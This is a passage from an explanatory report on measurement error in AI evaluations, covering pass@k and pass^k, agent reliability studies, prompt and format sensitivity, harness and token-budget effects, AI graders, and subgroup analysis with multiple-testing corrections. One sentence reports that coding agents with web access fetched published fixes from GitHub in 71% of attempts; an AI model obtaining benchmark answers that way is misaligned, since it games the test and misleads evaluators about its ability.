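The first system is better for a user who can try several times and recognise a correct result, for example by running a program's tests or checking a proof by computer. Without such a check, a high pass@5 helps little, because the user doesn't know which attempt to keep. The second system is better for a company that wants to automate a fixed set of tasks, because the company can find out which tasks the system fails and assign those to people.

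Pass^k applies to repeated attempts at the same task. A user with five different tasks, drawn at random, has the same 33% chance of five successes with either system. The second system has an advantage only when tasks recur or the user can tell in advance which ones it will fail.

To estimate the two measures from n runs of an item with c successes, evaluators can use

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

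pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from a. If four of five attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

Pass@k can also show what kind of improvement training has produced. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's pass@1 (its average score) on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points above the starting model's, but its pass@10 was only 0.2 points higher. Training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve within ten tries. Another model, s1.1-7B, was trained on written examples of reasoning and gained 5.7 points on pass@1 and 13.5 on pass@10, which suggests that it could solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

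### Whether agents became more reliable

The largest of these studies of agents' reliability comes from a group at Princeton University. Its first version, described in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The current version, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested each model on GAIA, whose tasks involve web browsing and work with files, and on 26 of the 50 customer-service tasks in the original τ-bench set. The other 24 contained errors.

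The researchers ran every task five times under normal conditions, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes remained inconsistent; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
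| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when conditions change | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, less so with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more realistic, but on GAIA agents did not get better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules |

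Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that improvements in accuracy don't automatically make agents reliable.

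The result depends partly on how they measured consistency. Their formula for the consistency of outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. In the long run, the system that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 1, while the system with an 80% chance on every task would score 0.36. With only five runs per task, the second system would score about 0.49 on average, because short series of runs often look more consistent than they are.

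A model that fails every task also has a long-run consistency of 1. If a newer model solves each of those tasks half the time, its long-run consistency falls to 0, although its pass^5 rises from 0% to 3% and most users would consider it an improvement. On difficult tasks, this metric can therefore fall simply because a model has started to succeed, even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. They note that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, probably because the models keep failing them.

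Two other choices may have hidden some progress. Two-ninths of the overall score comes from two metrics, for coping with faults and with new data formats, and it had little room to rise because most models already scored close to the maximum on both. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't offer that option and ran at their providers' default settings. Any extra randomness from those settings would make these models look less consistent than older ones tested at zero. Neither choice explains why agents remained poor at predicting their own failures on GAIA, so that result is stronger evidence that some kinds of reliability have lagged behind accuracy.

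In *New Paper*, a summary of the first version of the paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they doubt that the trend will continue in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable in about three years. The summary also includes outcome-consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but these may be out of date because the group has since acknowledged a mistake in the calculation as stated in an earlier version of the paper.

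*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four Princeton groups, for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world. Repeated runs can reveal problems in these areas only if evaluators examine everything the agent did as well as the final result. For example, two runs may both end with the right refund even though the agent skipped the identity check in one of them.

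Inconsistency may also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. Rabanser and colleagues think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. Current tests are far too small to confirm such figures. Even if all 130 attempts in five runs of the 26 τ-bench tasks were independent and succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 2.3%.

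## Variation between prompts, test set-ups and graders

Rerunning a model with the same prompt cannot show how its score would change with a different prompt. Two evaluators who test the same model on the same items may word the instructions differently, ask for answers in different formats or show different worked examples. They may also use different agent software, cut off long replies at different points or choose different graders. Any of these choices can change the score, and evaluators usually try only one version of each.

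### Early findings on format and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of answer options. They wrote rules for generating plausible formats with the same meaning, and drew ten formats at random for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 7.5 points among ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

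The format also affected which model scored higher. In comparisons of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, when one model led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so an evaluator who used a single format and an ordinary significance test would have confidently reported a different winner depending on the format.

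In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Chance could explain some of these reversals, because a task with 200 paraphrases has about 20,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items. A test of all the paraphrases together is better evidence, and it showed significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

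The character that separates worked examples in a prompt can also affect scores. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues tried 30 different separators, and the MMLU scores of three small open models varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its mean across the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be about 5.6 points. The 46-point gap between "@" and "?" is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary change of separator.

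### Adding prompts to the standard error

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with k prompt variants on the same n items and runs every combination r times. If the prompts and items are independent draws from wider populations, the variance of the average score is

σ²(prompt)/k + σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt×item)/(kn) + σ²(run)/(knr)

Here σ²(prompt) measures how much changing the prompt shifts the whole score, and σ²(item) measures how much the items differ in difficulty. The prompt×item variance measures how much a prompt's effect differs between items, since a prompt can help on some and hurt on others. σ²(run) is the run-to-run noise described in the previous section. The standard error is the square root of the total. Adding items reduces every term except σ²(prompt)/k, which shrinks only if the evaluator uses more prompts.

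Take a model that scores 70% on 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts. The items contribute √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 points. Ignoring the last two terms gives:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 1,000 items | √(3² + 1.45²) | 3.3 points |
| One prompt, 2,000 items | √(3² + 1.02²) | 3.2 points |
| Ten prompts, 1,000 items | √(3²/10 + 1.45²) | 1.7 points |

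The usual formula would give a standard error of 1.45 points for the first design, less than half the true figure. Doubling the items barely reduces the standard error, while using ten prompts cuts it almost in half. The evaluator can use ten prompts without collecting more answers by randomly assigning 100 of the 1,000 items to each prompt, and the standard error is still about 1.7 points.

When two models get the same prompts, any effect that the models share cancels out of the comparison. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' ideas about life on other planets, one rewording raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 4.26 to 6.57 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 3.20 to 5.40, so the gap between them hardly changed. But with another rewording, Gemini scored higher than Claude, 5.07 to 4.50. Each figure is an average of only ten responses, so the reversal may be partly luck.

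### Correct answers marked wrong

Some of the early sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On multiple-choice questions, evaluators often skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, on the science test ARC-Challenge ran from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 0.017, or 1.7 points.)

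Rankings also became steadier. The average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 when all prompts put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models on ARC-Challenge. On the harder GPQA-Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. An AI judge was not always necessary, because on the mathematics test MATH a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

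A model's average score can stay steady across prompt templates while its results on individual questions change. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on GPQA-Diamond only 52% of the questions had the same result with all 12 templates. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. In the variance formula, σ²(prompt×item) is large and σ²(prompt) is small.

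### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; posted in March, revised in October) tested eight models on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The alterations fall into four groups: word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrases. For five of the models, the table gives the drop, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst alteration in each group. The 95% intervals in brackets come from resampling the six benchmarks.

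| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 (4.2–10.1) | 1.9 (0.2–4.8) | 1.6 (0.3–4.5) | 0.4 (0.0–1.5) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 (4.1–17.2) | 0.8 (0.0–10.9) | 4.8 (0.6–11.6) | 5.7 (0.7–12.4) |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 (3.2–15.6) | 5.4 (4.3–7.1) | 0.8 (0.5–1.5) | 0.5 (0.2–1.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 (5.4–15.2) | 6.7 (2.6–13.1) | 1.9 (0.9–4.1) | 0.9 (0.2–2.0) |
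| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 (5.0–17.2) | 21.6 (15.1–28.5) | 14.8 (9.1–20.3) | 0.0 (0.0–1.1) |

The range from the best to the worst alteration in a group was usually about the same as the drop, because few alterations raised scores. Paraphrases were an exception for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score never fell below the original but varied by 3.2 points. Padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 1.9 points, but the range was 3.3 points because extra spaces raised the score.

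Padding hurt the two commercial models much less than most of the open ones, which suggests that this weakness has shrunk. Word-level changes hurt all the models by similar amounts. These changes were severe, since the default settings gave every word a 50% chance of a typo. The word-level group also contained six alterations, against three in each of the other groups, so its worst case had more chances to be bad. GPT-5's loss from paraphrases is harder to attribute to the test's design, although more reasoning might have reduced it. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

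Some failures depend on the answer format. Word-level changes to the prompts cut Qwen3 32B's score on the programming test HumanEval from 37% to 1%, because models copied stray spaces from the prompts into their programs, which then would not run.

Romanou and colleagues also conclude that rewording accounts for about half of the variance in most open models' results and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. These are shares of the variance in single right-or-wrong answers, not in benchmark scores. They include every answer that changes with the prompt, even if the changes cancel out in the score. They also include random variation, because each prompt had only one run. The researchers acknowledge that harsher alterations would raise the shares. An alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but without reruns it is unclear how many of those changes were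 due to chance.

### Rewording newer models' prompts

Studies of ordinary rewording mostly find effects of a few points. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing nearly 1,000 questions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 80.6% to 77.3% and GPT-4.1's from 94.0% to 89.7%. The newer model lost slightly more, and its error rate rose by about 70%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, found no statistically reliable shift in four models when Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 262 prompts. But each prompt was reworded separately, so quirks of wording could cancel out across prompts, which can't happen when every item uses the same set of instructions.

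Sensitivity to layout therefore seems smaller in the best models than in 2023 models, at least when the grader can recognise a correct answer. The evidence that sensitivity to wording has shrunk is weaker, and *AlienBench* suggests that it can still be large in open-ended tasks. The studies used different tasks, prompts and scoring, so their figures do not form a trend. Running the 2023 formats on current models would be a direct test.

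### Agent software and token budgets

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which supplies instructions and tools and manages the record of earlier steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

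A gap like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much a rerun would change the score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified tasks and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. They also compared the harnesses in pairs on 445 tasks for each of four models. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points.

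The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 14-point lead is probably partly due to luck, since it comes from two runs on only 45 tasks and is the largest of 21 such comparisons. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because some replies reached the limit on output tokens and OpenCode did not let the model continue after the cut-off. Readers can therefore mistake the effect of a token limit for a difference in programming ability.

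Other details of the set-up can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 0.267, but with 15 tasks that is a difference of four tasks, and luck in a single trial accounted for about two. Expressing the effect as a share of variance can make it look trivial. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variance in task outcomes to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. If agents solve about half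 the tasks, the variance of one outcome is 0.25, so the scaffold's 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of √(0.003 × 0.25), or 2.7 percentage points, between scaffolds. The model's 2.7% corresponds to 8.2 percentage points between models.

It is unclear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), higher-scoring models varied less across seven harnesses on one measure of success (correlation −0.73), but not when only full credit counted as success (+0.16).

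Harness effects count as error when a claim is about the model alone, but not when it is about the model and harness together, as it would be for a company buying both. Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks rank model-harness combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rank the models themselves with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks in the main dataset had results from just two harnesses.

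### AI graders and hidden measurement error

A single rating from an AI grader can be very uncertain. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge's output to build 90% prediction intervals for the rating that people would give a text. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a scale from 1 to 5, one method's intervals averaged 1.15 points wide for the factual consistency of summaries and 2.87 for their coherence. In both cases, more than 90% of the intervals contained the human rating. The whole scale is only 4 points wide, so readers can infer little from one coherence rating about how people would rate the summary.

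Averaging many ratings removes much of this noise, but not a judge's general tendency to be strict or lenient. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much each choice contributes to the uncertainty of an average score. The study, posted in April 2026, used 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate and replies from four models, which left 141 replies after exclusions. Three AI judges rated each reply as safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the grading instructions, several temperatures and eight repeats. Messing fitted a mixed model to the ratings and obtained these shares of the variance of the average:

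| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The wording of the grading instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, and repeats also mattered very little. An evaluator could add terms for judges to the earlier variance formula in the same way as for prompts. With J judges, the term for strictness is σ²(judge)/J, and more replies do not reduce it. Three judges are too few to estimate σ²(judge) precisely, but the three judge-related shares still totalled 68% to 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

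Messing then projected that using three judges and three wordings, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. Rating fewer replies with more judges could cut it by 9% without spending more.

These savings are projections, but Messing checked a similar redesign on MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge. At larger budgets, spreading the calls over several prompt wordings roughly halved the error compared with using one wording. This was partly because the test had only 200 items, so the single-wording design could not improve further once it had used them all. An evaluator with thousands of unused MMLU questions could have added more.

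Using more judges makes a score depend less on any one of them, but the judges can all share a bias, so human ratings are still needed as a check. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each reply separately. When the judges compared the replies directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

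### The mean, the best or the worst prompt

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that how to summarise scores across prompts depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how robust a model is to differences in users' wording needs the mean over prompts, while a company that will tune one prompt for its product should compare models by their best prompts. The choice can change how models compare. On one set of language tasks, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best prompt, but did worse on average because many paraphrases led to poor results.

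The best prompt also suits tests of the most a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, because a poorly written prompt would understate the danger. The worst prompt is more relevant to safety in everyday use because a developer cannot choose what users type. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best.

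Unlike the mean, the best and worst scores depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries. If scores across prompts have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will average about 74.6% and the worst about 65.4%. With 100 prompts, these become about 77.5% and 62.5%. A report that gives either extreme therefore needs to give the number of prompts too. An untested prompt may score lower than the worst one tested, especially if an attacker is looking for such a prompt.

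Part of the best prompt's score is luck, as it is when picking the best of several trained models, so the evaluator should test that prompt again on new items. The same problem arises on leaderboards when a developer submits many variants and publishes only the best score. Messing calculates that a developer with 27 variants could gain 56 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses, if one AI judge with one wording replaced the voters. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32 points.

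"Worst" can also mean the worst wording for each item, which is a much harsher test. Like pass^k, it requires success every time, so an item counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every wording. With ten wordings and an independent 80% chance of success on each, a model would get only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the items right.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

Calculating a standard error assumes that the tested prompts are a random sample, but evaluators normally write or choose them. Critics can therefore object that the spread between five chosen prompts is not a sampling distribution and doesn't show how much the score would vary with other prompts. The spread depends on the evaluator's choices, and will be large if they include odd prompts and small if they only make small edits to one prompt.

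One reply is to sample the prompts, as Sclar and colleagues did by drawing formats at random from a written grammar. The spread in their results then estimates how much scores vary across the formats the grammar allows. People still have to choose what goes into the grammar, but they can publish it for others to criticise.

Messing instead asks whether the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets one apart from the rest. They must set the same task, with the same answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. On the MMLU test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. Messing excluded a fifth wording that lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off replies. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance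 to 70%. Leaving the wording out is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a company whose users write such prompts would want to include it.

An evaluator can also report the average over a fixed, published set of prompts, but the result then applies only to those prompts. The choice of prompts adds no sampling error, so the interval needs to account only for variation between items and runs. Messing notes that an interval that also allows for new prompts and judges would be too wide for this purpose, with a hit rate of 99% to 100% instead of 95%.

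Benchmark questions aren't drawn at random either, so the objection applies equally to them. An evaluator who accepts a standard error for the questions has little reason in principle to reject one for the prompts. In practice, though, a benchmark may have 1,000 questions but only five prompts. If scores across five prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 8.6 points, even if the prompts were drawn at random.

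## Variation between subgroups and kinds of task

An average over many items, runs and prompts can still be a poor guide for a particular user if results differ between languages, groups of users or kinds of task. Researchers in software effort estimation had the same problem with prediction intervals, because some kinds of work are harder to predict than others.

### Four groups of tasks

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested their intervals on 145 tasks, which fall into four groups by size (small or large) and estimation method (by an expert, or with a tool or structured process). The mean relative error was similar in all four groups, but the standard deviation of balanced relative error (BRE) was twice as large in one group as in another.

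| Group | Tasks | Mean relative error | Mean BRE | Standard deviation of BRE | Expected hit rate of one 90% interval for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, expert | 56 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.44 | 94% |
| Large, expert | 49 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Small, tool or process | 16 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.32 | 99% |
| Large, tool or process | 24 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 92% |

The last column applies the bell-curve interval for all 145 tasks, a BRE of −0.94 to 0.74, to each group, assuming that errors within a group also follow a bell curve. The interval would contain the intended 90% of tasks overall, but only because it is too wide for the most predictable group and too narrow for the least predictable one, and these two faults cancel out. With separate intervals, the upper limit for a 1,000-hour estimate would fall from 1,740 to about 1,370 hours for small tasks estimated with a tool or process,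 and rise to about 2,000 hours for large tasks estimated by experts.

Intervals built separately for each group can also be inaccurate. Jørgensen and Sjøberg built 60% intervals for each group by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. These intervals contained 88% of the large tasks estimated by experts and 67% of the large tasks estimated with a tool or process. The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the error distributions. Kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extremely far from the rest, was 21 in the expert group and 0.3 in the other.

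A kurtosis of 21 among 49 tasks means that a single task accounts for at least two-fifths of the variance. Without that task, the group's standard deviation would fall from 0.63 to below 0.5, close to that of two other groups. Experts' estimates for large tasks may therefore be unusually unpredictable, or one estimate may have been very far off.

### Disaggregated evaluation

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses the term "disaggregated evaluation" for reporting a system's performance separately for each kind of task, product or group of users. The practice became well known in AI through *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned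 men. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and include its results for different groups.

AI companies now publish longer documents called system cards. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared several models on Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 42 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro had the same overall score. "High-resource" languages are those with plenty of training text.

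| Languages | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| 15 high-resource languages | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| 12 low-resource languages | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Igbo (one of the 12) | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| All 42 | 90.1% | 90.1% |

The overall average doesn't show how the two models differ across languages. Claude was slightly better on average in the first three groups, while GPT was better in the low-resource languages, especially Igbo. Anthropic gives no intervals, but if each language had all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the standard error of the 4.5-point gap in Igbo would be less than half a point.

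For the newer Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives only an average over 42 languages, 94.0%, so a reader can't tell whether the model has improved as much in Igbo as in English. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, still showed large differences between languages on a different test, of translation into less widely used languages. *M-GATE* (2026) reports an average score of 0.81 for that model, with 0.62 for Fijian and 0.92 for Maltese.

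The gap between two models' scores can also depend on the language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 79.0 on high-resource languages, a gap of 14 points. On low-resource languages, they scored 79.4 and 27.8, a gap of 51.6 points.

### Gaps by kind of task and user

For AI agents, the gap between English and other languages depends on the task. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages on tasks involving simulated apps, such as email and calendars. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks within three attempts in English and 73.6% in the other languages. The gap was 2.6 points on tasks that tested adaptability and 12.6 points on search tasks. An evaluator who tested only adaptability would have concluded that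 the agent worked almost as well in the other languages as in English.

The gap also depends on what counts as success. It was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 for a single attempt and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. Outside English, the agent could often still find a solution but did so less consistently.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap between languages to the agent, 35% to faulty translations of the tasks and 10% to the grader, so a raw comparison of languages would have considerably exaggerated the agent's weakness. They had an AI system sort the failures by cause, and people agreed with 91% of its verdicts in a sample of 140.

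Users who write in English may also get different results from one another. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored a prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, though not its misspellings, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent. Because the prompts were controlled variants, the study isolates the effect of the writing, but it doesn't measure how often non-native speakers write such prompts.

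Splitting a test by difficulty can change a ranking. Anthropic reports separate BioMysteryBench scores for biology problems that human experts had solved and for those they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the solved problems, 86.1% to 83.6%, but behind on the unsolved ones, 28.8% to 32.9%. Unless there were several hundred unsolved problems, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5's 7.7-point lead over Claude Mythos 5.1 on the unsolved problems is stronger evidence of a difference, especially as the two were only 1.1 points apart on the solved ones.

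Performance is sometimes similar across subgroups. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four frontier models preserved the meaning of medical texts equally well in low-resource and high-resource languages, although their wording was less similar to professional translations in the low-resource ones. The researchers used automatic measures, including translating texts back into the original language, which could miss errors that a native speaker would notice.

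### The cost of smaller groups

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 items correctly. The 95% interval is about ±2.8 points. If the evaluator splits the items into 20 equal groups, each group has 50 items, and the interval for a group at 70% is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.127, or ±13 points

To get back to ±2.8 points in every group, the evaluator would need 20,000 items.

Comparing many groups also produces false gaps. If the model's true accuracy is 70% in all 20 groups and the evaluator tests each group against that figure at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even without a significance test, the scores would look uneven, with the lowest of the 20 typically about 58% and the highest about 82%.

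This matters for worst-group scores, which report a system's result in the group where it did worst. They suit a reader who wants a minimum standard for everyone, but like worst-prompt scores, they partly reflect bad luck and depend on how many groups the evaluator compares. With five groups of 200 items, the same perfectly even model would have a typical worst-group score of 66% instead of 58%. Two models' worst-group scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator used the same groups for both. The evaluator can remove the bad luck by using half of the items to find the worst group and the other half to score it.

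Testing many small groups can produce false gaps and hide real ones. Caciolai and colleagues ran 280 significance tests, comparing English with each of ten other languages for four kinds of task and seven agents. With a 5% threshold for each test, about 14 would be significant by chance even if language made no difference. They also label an agent "cross-lingually robust" wherever the difference was not significant, but each test had only about 160 tasks. If changing the language alters the outcome on a fifth of the tasks, a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only when the gap is at least about 10 points. The evidence for an overall language gap is much stronger than the evidence for these individual results, because it combines many tests and every agent did worse outside English.

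### Fewer tests or stricter ones

An evaluator can limit false alarms by naming a few important groups before seeing the results. With three groups instead of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to 14%. However, the evaluator may not think to include the group with the real problem. If an unexpected gap appears later, the evaluator can treat it as tentative and test it again on new items.

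Another option is to test all the groups but demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 groups it becomes 0.05/20, or 0.0025. In the example, a group would count as worse only if it scored about 20 points below 70%, rather than 13. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but it makes real problems harder to find. The uncorrected test would flag a group with a true accuracy of 55% about 60% of the time, but the corrected test would flag it less than 30% of the time.

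The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03, and all the others exceed 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four groups, while Bonferroni flags one.

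The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A false alarm in a safety test might lead to a few hundred extra trials, whereas a missed problem could harm everyone in the group. For an early search, a lenient threshold followed by a second test is often better than a strict correction. A company that wants to advertise its model as better in one language should face the stricter test.

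### What pooling can hide

An evaluator can use partial pooling to adjust the scores themselves instead of demanding stronger evidence. In the 20-group example, suppose true accuracies differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of each group's score is about 6.5 points, so partial pooling gives a group's own score a weight of 5²/(5² + 6.5²), or 0.37. The lowest score would typically be about 55%, and pooling would raise it to 64%. On average this is a better estimate, because most of the apparent shortfall is bad luck.

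The same adjustment is harmful when a group really is much worse. If the model's true accuracy is 40% in one language and it scores 40% on the 50 items, pooling raises the estimate to 59%. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would miss more than half of the shortfall.

Kawano and colleagues checked how much pooling helps when the true group scores are known. They took answers from Microsoft's phi-4 model to 9,324 questions of 34 types and estimated its accuracy on each type from a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. Estimates based only on each type's own sampled questions had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it.

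Using results from earlier models helped much more. The researchers knew what share of those models had answered each question correctly, and used this to correct for samples that happened to be unusually easy or hard. They also pulled each estimate towards what the earlier results predicted for that type, sharing more information between types from the same benchmark. The typical error fell to 5.9 points, an improvement that would otherwise have required nearly twice as many graded questions.

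Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time on average across all 34 types. As with the effort intervals, the hit rate could be lower in some groups, and pooling is most likely to fail for an unusual group. Publishing each group's own score and number of items beside the pooled estimate would let readers see how far pooling moved each score.

Neither pooling nor more data corrects a biased sample. Companies often review conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with a set of rated conversations by selecting disliked replies about twice as often as others. The resulting estimates of satisfaction were biased. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals contained the true value less often.

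### Noise or a real difference

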